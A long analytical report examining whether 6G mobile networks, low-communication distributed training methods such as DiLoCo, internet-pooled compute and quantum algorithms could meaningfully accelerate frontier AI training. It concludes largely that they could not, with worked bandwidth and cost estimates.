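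The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. Each step would take about 5 seconds of computing, and the analysis allows at most a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange updates, so training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. Distance adds little delay, since light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. To send the updates in the remaining time, each pair of neighbouring sites needs a link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the data centres and more for the chips.

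Developers have already split training between data centres on a smaller scale. Besides Google's Gemini runs, Epoch AI cites a test in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Fibre between sites is a minor expense for a company that can afford thousands of processors at each one, so the company has no reason to use a radio link that is hundreds of thousands of times slower.

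### Low-communication training

The case for 6G looks better if training can manage with far less communication. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published an algorithm called DiLoCo that works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, up to 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find the total change it has made.
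4. The sites average their changes and apply the result to the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds.
5. Each site takes the updated model and starts again.

If the sites exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less of it. According to Epoch AI, this makes the model only slightly worse, but the effect grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight harms the model as much as losing a third of the computing. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a run at a single site to produce an equally good model.

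Waiting longer between exchanges also makes the trained model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) trained a small language model on two machines and measured its perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Ordinary training reached 34.1. DiLoCo sent 94 gigabytes and reached 35.4 when the machines exchanged updates every 128 steps, and sent 24 gigabytes and reached 36.4 when they did so every 512 steps. A newer method that also compresses the updates sent only 7 gigabytes and reached 35.5. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to the averaging. Copies that train apart for a long time drift in different directions, and their average may be worse than a model trained in one place.

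DiLoCo sends its updates all at once, so it needs a fast link briefly and none in between. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends their updates in turn while training continues. It also cuts each number it sends to 4 bits. These changes reduce the required bandwidth to about a hundredth of what ordinary data parallelism needs.

Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites train without waiting for each other. In the method described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each group of chips sends fragments to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and carries on without groups that have failed or fallen behind. In tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, the results were about as good as those of ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that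 Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training. Average benchmark scores were 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training.

A good 6G connection might well reach 0.84 Gbit/s, which is the best argument that a mobile network could carry training traffic. But low-communication methods make a faster link less valuable, because they let developers use the links they already have. Douillard points out that existing internet connections between data centres could supply 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

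The bandwidth needed also rises with the size of the model. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each come to 500 gigabytes. If each training step took 5 seconds, the sites would need 8 Gbit/s to exchange them every 100 steps, or 1.6 Gbit/s to exchange them every 500. Any data centre with enough chips to be useful can get that much over fibre.

Google has other reasons for this research. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can resize itself after a failure. The method also lets developers add spare chips, if they have any, to a run that has already started. In one test, a run that had four times its usual number of chips for part of the time finished in 38% less time, using the same total amount of computing.

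### Training over the public internet

Several companies want to pool spare computers over the internet to train AI models. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is no fundamental technical obstacle to this, even though internet links are about 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre. Pluralis builds such systems, so it would benefit if others agreed.

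Prime Intellect, another of these companies, has the best-known results. It used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The computers exchanged updates every 100 steps, using 8 bits per number. They worked alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges, which took 7 minutes each, or about 16% of the total time. Sending one copy of the updates in 7 minutes takes about 190 Mbit/s. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a conventional model trained with a similar amount of computing.

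INTELLECT-2 used the internet for reinforcement learning, which suits slow links better. More than 800 computers ran a model with 32 billion parameters to generate attempts at problems, and other computers used the results to train it. An attempt is only text, so it takes almost no time to upload. The computers also have to download new versions of the model, but they can keep working with one that is several steps out of date. At 16 bits per parameter, the model is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 Mbit/s and 85 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. A faster download could make a real difference, but a computer that can hold a model this large is normally on a wired connection. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for its larger INTELLECT-3.

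*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) is designed for the consumer-grade connections that such projects use. It lets the copies of the model differ slightly after each exchange, so that computers spend less time waiting for an exact average. The resulting models are about as good as DiLoCo's or slightly worse.

Epoch AI concludes that much larger training runs over the internet are technically feasible. With stronger compression, INTELLECT-1's developers could in theory have trained a model eight times as large over the same links. By the same reasoning, links five times as fast would allow a model five times as large, which would take 25 times as much computing to train under the usual scaling rule. 6G could provide faster links to homes and small offices without fibre.

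But the largest training runs over the internet have used about 1,000 times less computing than Grok 4, and according to the analysis, computing power, not bandwidth, will probably limit such runs. At its peak, the protein-simulation project Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, or 4% of Grok 4's run. Internet training has grown about 20× a year and at that rate would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks it unlikely to do so this decade. It also expects frontier companies to avoid this approach, since they can afford efficient data centres.

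### Whether phones and base stations could join in

DiLoCo is based on federated learning, a method for training on many phones or other devices without collecting their data. Each device downloads a shared model, trains it on its own data and sends back the changes, which a server averages. If each device takes one equal-sized step per round, this is the same as ordinary data parallelism, so the same arithmetic applies on a wireless network.

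Memory is the main obstacle. A high-end phone has perhaps 16 gigabytes, so at least 500 phones would have to share one copy of a trillion-parameter model during training. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between copies, but phones sharing a copy would also have to exchange activations constantly. Pluralis has compressed that traffic up to 100-fold and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' computers, but a trillion-parameter model is over 100 times larger.

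A very large number of phones could in principle supply the computing power. If each phone managed a trillion useful operations per second for eight hours a night, matching Grok 4's training run in 100 nights would take about 170 million phones, even with no time lost to communication or to phones dropping out. At 5 watts, the work would drain a typical phone battery in about four hours, so owners would have to leave their phones charging. CSIS lists computing power and battery life among the limits of AI on devices. The system would also have to cope with phones leaving at any moment. Decoupled DiLoCo can continue when members drop out, but each member is a group of data-centre chips that holds a whole model.

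Phones can train small models together, but even then a faster network would save little time. A model with a billion parameters is 2 gigabytes, and a phone would have just about enough memory to train it. Uploading a phone's changes to the model takes about 5 minutes at 50 Mbit/s and half a minute at 500 Mbit/s. If the phones train for an hour between uploads, the faster link shortens each round of training and uploading by about 7%.

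Base stations equipped for AI-RAN are more plausible. If each site had an NVIDIA Blackwell data-centre processor that was free for training half the time and then ran at 30% of its rated speed, about 39,000 sites could do the arithmetic of Grok 4's training run in 100 days. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the processor's rated speed for 4-bit numbers and assumes that operators would pay for such powerful chips at every site.

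The memory problem would remain, because even with 288 gigabytes per processor, each copy of a trillion-parameter model would need 28 to 70 processors. These fit in one rack in a data centre, but in a mobile network each would be on a different mast. The most frequent traffic would then have to travel between masts over the fibre behind the base stations, so the speed of the radio link to users would make no difference.

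### What else enters and leaves a training run

A cluster also exchanges data with the outside world. Avesani and colleagues separate the traffic between chips from the traffic that brings in training data, saves copies of the model and lets engineers monitor the run. At about four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens of training text are 40 terabytes. Over a 90-day run, that is 41 Mbit/s, which an ordinary broadband connection could deliver. Saved copies of a large model are much bigger, but they go over wires to storage systems, and developers have no reason to send them by radio.

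Radio links don't delay any part of any published frontier training run, so faster mobile networks would save essentially no training time. That would change only if developers began to rely on chips they could reach only by radio. Most such chips today are in phones, which have far too little capacity for frontier training.

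## Whether 6G would bring better data, cheaper inference or more revenue

Even if a mobile network carried no training traffic, it could help developers build better models by delivering data they would otherwise lack, making models cheaper to run, or bringing in customers who provide revenue to buy chips.

### Data from cars and robots

BCG claims that devices connected by 6G will supply data for better models. Robotaxis are a good test of this claim because they carry many sensors and already operate commercially. Waymo, Google's sister company, reached 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Waymo Releases New Custom Chip*.

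A self-driving car produces too much raw data to send over a mobile network. EdgeConneX's *Data Ingest for Autonomous Fleets* puts the amount at roughly a terabyte per hour, or 2.2 Gbit/s. 6G wouldn't solve the problem. At 500 Mbit/s, the ITU's higher target for 6G downloads, the data from one hour of driving would take 4.4 hours to send. Technicians can instead remove the discs after a shift and load them at a data centre near the depot. EdgeConneX sells this service, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

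Engineers can select only the useful data to upload instead. Suppose a robotaxi keeps 20 gigabytes (160 gigabits) a day, mostly from unusual situations. That averages 1.9 Mbit/s over 24 hours. Uploading it takes 53 minutes at 50 Mbit/s, 5 minutes at 500 Mbit/s, and less than 3 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s cable at the depot, where the car has to stop to charge anyway.

Some real fleets may send more. I-Connect007's *5G Networks Have a Paramount Role in Autonomous Vehicle Connectivity* reports that the research firm Gartner forecast over a terabyte a month per car by 2025. According to an industry feature in Mobile World Live, each car in Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi fleet, uploads 100 gigabytes a day over mobile networks.

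| Data from one car per day | Average rate over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 20 GB, the example above | 1.9 Mbit/s |
| 33 GB, Gartner's forecast for 2025 | 3.1 Mbit/s |
| 100 GB, Apollo Go | 9.3 Mbit/s |
| 8 TB, all raw data from eight hours of driving | 740 Mbit/s |

6G would be most useful between the last two rows, for a car that had to send perhaps a terabyte a day while still on the road. But a training run lasts for months, so data that arrive the next morning are just as useful.

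Ericsson, which hopes to sell 6G equipment, largely agrees that today's technology is enough for this. Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026) lists "(near) real-time training data collection" among the uses a single 5G network can support for self-driving vehicles. Routine reports from the car need 1 to 10 Mbit/s and can tolerate some delay.

The best objection is that a network that can handle a few hundred cars may not handle millions. Ryokichi Onishi, a Toyota engineer who chairs an industry group for connected cars, makes this point in ITS Digest's *AECC Maps Out Requirements of 5G Network Services to Advance Connected Vehicles*, saying that current mobile networks were not designed for such heavy uplink traffic, although his group's document asks for better 5G services. If each sent 20 gigabytes a day, 100,000 robotaxis would send 60 petabytes a month.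 That is 0.03% of the world's mobile traffic, or about 0.3% of its uplink traffic if uploads make up a tenth of the total. Millions of cars in the same cities could strain the network, but their owners could still wait to upload the data by cable or Wi-Fi.

Gaps in coverage can matter more than speed. In SlashGear's *Do Tesla's Cybercabs Really Need Starlink?*, Elon Musk says Tesla will add satellite links to its cars because parts of Silicon Valley have poor mobile service. His examples of uses are passengers' calls, work and entertainment, not training data. He owns a large share of SpaceX, which runs Starlink.

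Robots can already send a lot of data over 5G, at least on private sites. *5G Advanced Facilitates Multi Robot Collaboration* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes a private network that uses an improved version of 5G. Its designers aim to give each robot 200 Mbit/s of uplink, enough to send 720 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift.

### What frontier models could learn from these data

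Apollo Go's 500 cars would send 50 terabytes a day at the reported rate, while the text for a 10-trillion-token training run is about 40 terabytes. So physical-world data isn't scarce by volume, and a developer with access to a fleet doesn't need 6G to get it. But much of the video shows ordinary roads, and a model may learn far less from a terabyte of it than from a terabyte of text.

Waymo (2026) uses vision-language models trained with Gemini, a general model, to give its driving system hints in unfamiliar situations. It finds that these models reason well but respond too slowly for real-time control and don't have enough spatial awareness on their own.

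That last weakness is the best reason to think that sensor data could improve general models. A model trained on more driving or robot data might judge distances and movement better. This would help most with robotics and wouldn't necessarily make the model better at mathematics, programming or AI research. Video from smart glasses might be more broadly useful, because it could show people doing all kinds of tasks while they talk. But glasses can store a recording and upload it over home Wi-Fi, so collecting this video wouldn't require 6G.

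The law also restricts how companies can use this data. Waymo's privacy policy lists external cameras, lidar (laser sensors), radar and microphones among the company's sources of information. Such sensors inevitably record passers-by. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, including images of recognisable people. The EU's Data Act also requires a manufacturer to have a contract with the user before using even non-personal data from a connected product.

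6G wouldn't remove the commercial and regulatory obstacles to getting data. Google and Waymo have the same parent company and may find it easy to share data, subject to those rules. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to buy access from a fleet owner or build their own devices. Robotaxi companies also need permission to operate, and Just Auto reports that Waymo considers differences between state rules the biggest obstacle to its US growth.

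### Whether users would get faster answers

BCG puts typical mobile delays at 20 to 40 ms and says the 6G target for the radio link is under 10 ms. A user might therefore save 10 to 30 ms per exchange. Whether users would notice depends on how long the rest of the exchange takes.

| Use | Assumed total time | Share saved by 10 ms | Share saved by 30 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent's task | 1 hour | 0.0003% | 0.0008% |
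| A reasoning model's answer | 10 seconds | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| A spoken reply | 0.5 seconds | 2% | 6% |
| Remote guidance of a vehicle | 0.1 seconds | 10% | 30% |

An agent that works for an hour in a data centre usually needs the radio link only to receive the request and deliver the result. Its repeated calls to a model travel over wired links, so 6G's millisecond savings don't accumulate with each call.

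Network delay matters for voice because people notice short pauses in conversation. A steadier connection might matter more than a faster one, since a delay that occasionally jumps to half a second is more annoying than a constant 30 ms. 6G's designers want to make delays more predictable, which would improve spoken assistants and glasses that label what the wearer sees.

Even a 30 ms delay can matter for a fast robot, because at 10 metres per second it covers 30 centimetres in that time. Peck's *How 5G-A GigaUplink kept a robot half-marathon on track* describes 21 humanoid robots that raced in Beijing in April 2026 at up to that speed, using an improved 5G network. The account comes largely from the companies that supplied the network, but it suggests 5G can already serve some demanding robots.

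Engineers avoid making safety depend on any radio link, because links fail. Analysys Mason (2026) says fully cloud-based driving is confined to test beds, while other vehicles run all safety-critical work on board. Waymo's own chip processes sensor data inside the car at more than 1,000 trillion operations per second, so the car can act within milliseconds. Remote helpers need a delay below 100 ms, but Ericsson says cars use remote help for less than 1% of their operating time.

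### Whether AI traffic will overload mobile networks

A network could have low delays when it is quiet and still fail when too many people upload video at once. The need for upload capacity is a better argument for 6G than the milliseconds it would save, but AI traffic is still very small. On one operator's network, generative AI's share of mobile traffic rose from 0.06% to 0.31% in 18 months, according to the press release for Ericsson's November Mobility Report (Ericsson, 2026). About 30% of the AI traffic was uplink, compared with roughly 10% for mobile traffic in general. By those figures, generative AI accounted for only about 1% of all uploads.

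If the share kept growing fivefold every 18 months, it would reach nearly 8% in three years. Ericsson warns against assuming that other operators will see the same growth. Mobile networks worldwide carried 229 exabytes (229 billion gigabytes) a month in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Video makes up almost 80% of mobile data traffic. In *AI mobile data traffic is rising hugely*, Hale (2026) interprets Ericsson's figures as showing that AI isn't yet putting much strain on networks.

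New devices could change this. Ericsson estimates that smart glasses need 1 to 10 Mbit/s of uplink, depending on the use, but that an always-on assistant sending one compressed picture every ten seconds needs only about 0.14 Mbit/s. Over eight hours, that assistant would still upload about 500 megabytes, a quarter of what the average user now uploads in a month.

Ericsson also modelled a typical urban area in 2031. In its middle scenario, 43% of subscribers use an AI assistant on their phones for 10 minutes a day and 7% use one on glasses for 28 minutes a day. Together with AI gaming, companions and connected cameras, these assistants help raise uplink traffic to three times its 2025 level, or five times with heavier use. Even in the heavy-use scenario, AI applications account for only 20% of the growth in total traffic, and most traffic is still downloads.

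Some users already have too little uplink capacity, especially at the edge of a base station's coverage. Operators can add capacity with 5G software, better antennas, more masts and more spectrum. Ericsson argues that these upgrades won't be enough if the new uses become common, and that 6G could allocate uplink capacity more flexibly. Ericsson would profit from all these upgrades, but its argument is plausible. If Ericsson is right, 6G would prevent poor service for AI users in busy places during the 2030s.

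### AI models in base stations

With AI-RAN, graphics processors replace some of a base station's specialised hardware. They process the radio signals and can also run AI models in quieter hours, when they would otherwise be idle.

Ericsson's *Supporting AI-driven mobile applications with a 6G AI compute continuum* describes a broader version, with processors at base stations and at larger sites deeper in the network. A device would send demanding tasks to whichever site suited them. At a trade show in 2024, Ericsson demonstrated a lightweight headset that relied on the network for object recognition. Moving that work off the device could make glasses lighter and extend their battery life. The article also mentions prototypes with robots, drones and vehicles, but it gives no costs or estimates of how busy the processors would be.

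A single base station couldn't easily run a frontier model, because a trillion parameters don't fit in the memory of one Rubin processor even at 4 bits each. It would more likely run a small model for simple tasks. Ericsson acknowledges that when memory is short, some devices would have to use a copy with less precise parameters, which gives worse answers.

Inference also costs more per token at small sites. To produce each token, a processor has to read the model's active parameters from memory. In a data centre, dozens of customers can share each read, but at a base station with three customers, at most three can.

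How often the processors are in use matters just as much. Suppose a data centre keeps its processors busy 80% of the time, while a base station's processor is free for half the day and runs AI work for half of those free hours, or 25% of the time. If both processors cost the same, each hour of AI work at the base station carries 3.2 times as much of the purchase cost.

The operator needs some processor for the radio work anyway, so only the extra cost of a more powerful one should count. In this example, AI-RAN is cheaper only if that extra cost is below 31% of the price of a data-centre processor, assuming equal running costs and equal output per hour. NVIDIA's estimate of $5 in revenue for every $1 invested also depends on how many spare hours operators sell. If the estimate is based on selling all of them and operators sell only half, the revenue falls to $2.50.

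People near a base station are also likely to want AI at the same times as they make calls and watch videos, when the processor is busy with radio traffic. An operator could run less urgent jobs at night, but those don't need to be near the user, so any data centre with spare capacity could run them.

AI-RAN could still help frontier developers by freeing some of their own chips. Suppose a developer uses half its computing for training and half for inference, and 5% of the inference moves to base stations. If all the freed chips went to training, training compute would rise by 5%. At the current growth rate of effective compute, this would be a one-off gain of about a week.

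### Whether new devices would pay for more training

Ericsson's June 2026 *Mobility Report* suggests that 6G could start a "supercycle", in which people replace their devices unusually quickly for several years. Ericsson (2026) expects AI agents, mature smart glasses and physical AI devices to encourage these purchases. But the money would go first to makers of devices, chips and network equipment. AI developers would benefit only if people also paid them more than they would have with 5G.

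Smart glasses show why it is uncertain whether 6G would bring more revenue. Companies shipped about 10 million pairs in 2025, and analysts expect two to three times as many in 2026. Some early models already connect over 4G, and Ericsson expects the next step to be RedCap (reduced capability), a simpler form of 5G for small devices. People can therefore start paying for AI on glasses years before 6G arrives, and the modems that makers are adopting are slower than those in ordinary 5G phones.

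Ericsson forecasts 590 million 6G subscriptions by the end of 2032. In a generous case, one subscriber in ten would pay AI developers $10 a month more than they would have on 5G, and developers would put half of that revenue into training. They would receive about $7.1 billion a year and spend about $3.5 billion of it on training. The data centres for Epoch AI's imagined 10-gigawatt training run would cost about $90 billion, not counting chips.

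Even a larger sum would save little time, because spending on AI is already growing fast. A lasting 10% increase in training compute would save about two weeks if effective compute grows 14× a year. If growth slowed to 3× a year by the 2030s, the same 10% would save about a month. The new revenue may not buy that much extra compute, because when developers can't get enough chips or electricity, some of it only raises the price of what is available.

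### What happened with 5G

The promises made for 5G were much like those now made for 6G. Ericsson's slide deck *5G Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) promised a latency of 5 ms and quoted a claim that sending a week of data from a self-driving car would take just over 2 days instead of 230. Sending the 2 petabits in that example in just over 2 days would require a steady 10 Gbit/s or more from a single car.

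According to BCG, 5G speeds are typically below 1 Gbit/s. Even at 1 Gbit/s, the transfer would take 23 days. Latency is typically 20 to 40 ms, instead of the promised 5 ms. Yet Apollo Go's reported 100 gigabytes a day is about 3 terabytes a month, well above Gartner's forecast for 2025. Companies found ways to collect data from cars even though 5G fell short of its advertised performance.

Much of what 5G was supposed to offer needs a standalone network, which has a 5G core instead of a 4G one. Most operators began with the 4G core because it let them launch sooner. By November 2026, almost 100 of the 390 operators with commercial 5G had launched standalone networks. Ericsson had lowered its forecast for standalone subscriptions in June, partly because of slow adoption in Latin America, Europe and the Middle East.

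Standalone networks allow network slicing, which reserves part of a network for a particular use. Ericsson counts 106 commercial services based on slicing, up from 65 a year earlier. They include guaranteed connections for broadcasters, payment terminals and crowded events, but don't supply anything that developers need to build a better model. BCG says operators have struggled to make money from many of 5G's advanced features.

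6G could do better than 5G, because operators may launch it with a new core network from the start and because AI devices already exist. But frontier AI improved quickly while most 5G operators still lacked a standalone network, so its progress didn't depend on one, though a better network might have helped somewhat.

BCG wrote its report with Qualcomm, so it had an incentive to credit 5G with improving AI. The 5G benefits it lists include home broadband, private factory networks, online video and connected ambulances, but not better AI models. BCG does say that mobile access helped generative AI reach 100 million users within months. It also says that rapid adoption of AI made 5G services more valuable, but that is an effect of AI on 5G.

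## Whether a quantum computer could train a large model faster

Researchers have proposed quantum algorithms for several parts of training, from choosing a run's settings to replacing gradient descent. In theory, most of them take fewer steps than the ordinary methods, but each step is much slower.

### How much slower each step is

Gundlach and colleagues build their estimate of the slowdown from three factors:

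- An operation on a superconducting quantum computer takes about 10^3 times as long as one on an ordinary chip.
- Error correction makes it slower by another factor of 10^2.
- For the same money, graphics processors do about 10^8 times as many operations in parallel.

These multiply to 10^13. Rental prices give the same figure. IBM's 27-qubit processor cost $1.60 a second to rent and can do about 2 million operations a second, or 20,000 after error correction. That is roughly 10^4 operations per dollar, or 10^5 if several qubits work at once. An NVIDIA H100 does 2 × 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 to $4 an hour, or about 10^18 operations per dollar.

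With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer is therefore faster only when the problem size N exceeds 10^26, the point at which 10^13 × √N equals N. For a problem of size 10^20, it would still be 1,000 times slower.

The 10^13 slowdown is a rough estimate. Quantum computers are prototypes, and their prices may fall a long way. But the estimate also favors quantum computers. It treats the 27 physical qubits as logical qubits, although each logical qubit takes hundreds of physical ones. It also counts one quantum gate as equal to one 16-bit calculation, which would take a hundred gates or more. Even if the true slowdown were 1,000 times smaller, the crossover point for a quadratic speedup would still be 10^20.

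Running time is another limit. Gundlach and colleagues allow a month for any one part of the training process. At 20,000 operations a second, a quantum computer could do about 5 × 10^10 steps in that time, enough for Grover's algorithm to search roughly 10^21 items. That is well short of the 10^26 at which the search would become worthwhile. Using more machines doesn't help much, because 100 machines that each search a hundredth of the list finish only 10 times sooner than one machine searching all of it.

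### Grover's algorithm for settings, actions and weights

Before a large training run, developers choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the number of layers. Trying N combinations one by one would take N training runs. Grover's algorithm would need about √N, but each would have to run on the quantum computer.

Gundlach and colleagues list several conditions. Each combination has to produce the same result every time, because Grover's algorithm easily fails when the test is noisy, and ordinary training is full of random choices. The training data have to be available in quantum memory, or a small sample has to stand in for them. A blind search of N² combinations also has to beat a smarter ordinary search of N. The largest deep learning hyperparameter search they know of ran several hundred experiments, while they estimate from their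 model that a quantum advantage requires a search size of about 10^24.

In reinforcement learning, an AI system repeatedly chooses the action predicted to work best. Grover's algorithm could find that action among N options in √N steps too, but it would be worthwhile only with more than 10^20 options. A language model typically chooses among about 100,000 tokens.

Quantum search is more promising for problems that the model almost never solves. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 attempts to find a correct solution. A variant of Grover's algorithm called amplitude amplification needs only about 100 rounds. But each round has to run the whole model on the quantum computer, so with a slowdown of 10^13, the method is faster only if fewer than one attempt in 10^26 succeeds. Developers would do better to train on easier problems first.

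Gundlach and colleagues see some hope in searching directly for a network's weights (its parameters) if each weight can take only two values. But the number of possible networks doubles with every weight, which makes the search space far too large for a frontier model. A month of Grover search would cover every setting of about 70 weights, and DeepSeek V3 has 685 billion.

### Matrix multiplication and attention

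Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, so a faster method would be valuable. The textbook method takes about N³ steps to multiply two matrices with N rows and N columns. Faster non-quantum methods reduce this to about N^2.8, or in theory to N^2.37. A quantum method takes about N²/ε steps, where ε is the error the user will accept. It needs at least N² steps if it has to write out all N² entries of the result.

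Even with no penalty for accuracy, the quantum method therefore saves a factor of N, the width of the matrices, over the textbook one. The matrices in Meta's large model Llama 3 405B are about 16,000 entries wide. Saving a factor of 10^13 would require matrices 10^13 entries wide, and at 2 bytes per entry, one such matrix would fill the memory of about 700 trillion Rubin processors.

Quantum methods do better when the user wants only part of the result. Finding a single entry or an average can take about √N steps. Multiplying a matrix by one list of numbers can take N steps instead of N². But in training, the next layer needs the whole result. Developers also process many tokens together, which graphics processors do efficiently.

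Attention is the part of a language model that compares each token with the others. For N tokens, the number of steps in the ordinary calculation grows as N². If only k other tokens matter to each one, the number of steps in a quantum method grows as roughly N^1.5 × √k. With a million tokens and k = 100, the quantum method takes about 100 times fewer steps.

| Task | Steps saved by the quantum method | Further improvement needed to break even |
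|---|---|---|
| Trying 500 combinations of hyperparameters | 22-fold | 4 × 10^11 |
| Choosing among 100,000 tokens | 316-fold | 3 × 10^10 |
| Attention over a million tokens, 100 relevant to each | 100-fold | 10^11 |
| Multiplying matrices 16,000 wide | 16,000-fold | 6 × 10^8 |

Another algorithm estimates the total signal reaching each neuron instead of adding up every connection. With 16,000 connections per neuron, this reduces the number of steps needed to run the model by a factor of at most about 16,000. In training, the number of steps grows faster than the amount of data, and after about 270 million examples the algorithm would take more steps than ordinary training.

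Gundlach and colleagues extend hardware trends to forecast when quantum computers would gain an advantage with each kind of algorithm. They vary the growth rates and multiply the algorithms' hidden overhead by factors from 0.001 to 10,000. In almost every case, quantum computers gain no advantage in matrix multiplication before 2050. Faster growth in the number of physical qubits makes little difference because running time becomes the limit before qubit count does, so faster gates would help more.

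### Solving linear equations

An exponential speedup could overcome a slowdown of 10^13 much more easily. If a quantum computer needed log₂ N steps where a classical computer needed N, it would be faster once N exceeded about 5 × 10^14, which is only about 50 times the number of tokens in a current training set.

The best-known candidate is the HHL algorithm, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, which appear throughout statistics and machine learning. For example, the equations 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 10 have the solution x = 1 and y = 3. HHL would produce a qubit whose two amplitudes are in the ratio 1 to 3. Measuring it would return 0 with 10% probability and 1 with 90% probability, so the user would have to run the algorithm many times to work out the ratio.

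The advantage comes with larger systems, because forty qubits have enough amplitudes for a trillion unknowns. For N unknowns, HHL's running time grows with log N, while the time for a comparable ordinary method grows with N. To keep that advantage, the problem has to meet several conditions, most of which Gundlach and colleagues take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson:

- The computer can load the right-hand side of the equations quickly.
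- Each equation involves only a few of the unknowns.
- The condition number is small. This number measures how strongly the solution can magnify small errors in the input, and the running time rises with it.
- The user doesn't need the whole solution.
- The equations don't boil down to a few underlying patterns. If they do, ordinary algorithms can also solve them in time that grows very slowly with N.

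Neural-network training rarely meets all of these conditions. For example, Newton's method takes better-aimed steps than gradient descent, but for N parameters it has to invert a matrix with N² entries. HHL might invert the matrix very quickly, but moving the data in and out would still take about N operations per step, and nobody has shown that the result would beat gradient descent.

Neven, Lloyd and Alexander Zlokapa proposed another use in 2021. Very wide neural networks behave much like a simpler kind of model that a computer can fit by solving linear equations. With HHL, the fitting time could grow with only the logarithm of the number of examples. The three checked that the necessary conditions held for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but Gundlach and colleagues doubt that they hold in machine learning generally. The method also outputs only the predictions that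 a trained network would make, not a set of weights that developers could run on ordinary chips.

Grouping the training data may suit a quantum computer better. Developers group similar documents or images to remove duplicates and choose the most useful examples. In one experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this kind of selection made training much more efficient. If the data fall into clear groups, the running time of a quantum version of the grouping algorithm hardly depends on the number of examples. The quantum version would need QRAM, and it would leave the training calculation unchanged.

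### Getting the data in and the answer out

In the leading design for QRAM, called the bucket brigade, switches form a tree with the stored data at the ends of its branches. Each switch sends a request left or right, so the request passes through only about 40 switches to reach one of a trillion items. The other switches stay idle and cause few errors.

But the tree still contains about as many switches as there are items. Correcting errors would mean working on all of them, which would cancel the benefit of the short path. A Grover search of a trillion items makes around a million requests, so without error correction each switch could fail at most about once in 40 million uses. Today's quantum gates fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 uses. HHL and similar algorithms can tolerate much higher error rates than Grover search.

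Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew suggest in a 2023 survey that these problems might limit QRAM to about 2^40 items, roughly a trillion. At the current slowdown, even an exponential speedup outweighs the slowdown only above 5 × 10^14 items, about 500 times more than such a memory could hold. The slowdown would have to fall by a factor of about 400 before a QRAM of that size could hold enough items for the quantum computer to be faster. Gundlach and colleagues say that building error-corrected QRAM may be as hard as building the quantum computer itself, or impossible.

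Reading the answer is just as difficult. Measuring the quantum state destroys it, so each new measurement requires another run. Even with the best methods, recovering all N values with error ε takes at least about N/ε² runs. For a trillion parameters and an error of 1%, that is 10^16 runs, which would take 300 million years at one second each.

Developers could avoid this by leaving the model on the quantum computer and reading out only its predictions. They would then need quantum hardware for every prediction, which would be as slow for inference as for training.

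### Training as one large set of equations

In 2024 Junyu Liu and colleagues published a method in *Nature Communications* that replaces the whole sequence of training steps with one linear system. Its running time grows with the number of training steps but only with a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, call it the first theoretical demonstration they know of that a quantum computer could speed up a full training routine exponentially. They describe how it works:

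1. Write each gradient-descent update as a formula that contains the parameters and their products with one another.
2. Treat every product as a new unknown, which makes the equations linear.
3. Ignore products above a chosen length, since the list would otherwise never end.
4. Put the equations for all the training steps into one system.
5. Solve the system with a relative of HHL, so that the final parameters appear among the amplitudes.
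6. Measure the largest of them.

A network with one parameter shows how the second and third steps work. Suppose each update changes the parameter u to u − 0.1u². Starting from 0.5, u goes to 0.475 and then to 0.4524. Writing v for u² makes the update u − 0.1v, which is linear. But v also changes at each step, and its new value depends on u³. If the method ignores u³ and leaves v at 0.25, the second update gives 0.4500. If it includes u³ as a third unknown, the second update gives 0.4525, very close to the correct 0.4524.

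For a trillion parameters, products of up to three parameters, and 100 training steps, the system has about 10^38 unknowns, which would fit into 127 logical qubits. An ordinary computer couldn't store that many unknowns, but it doesn't need to, because it can carry out the original updates one at a time.

The method needs several things to be true of the network:

- **Sparsity.** Each update can depend on only a few parameters, so developers would have to remove most of the network's connections.
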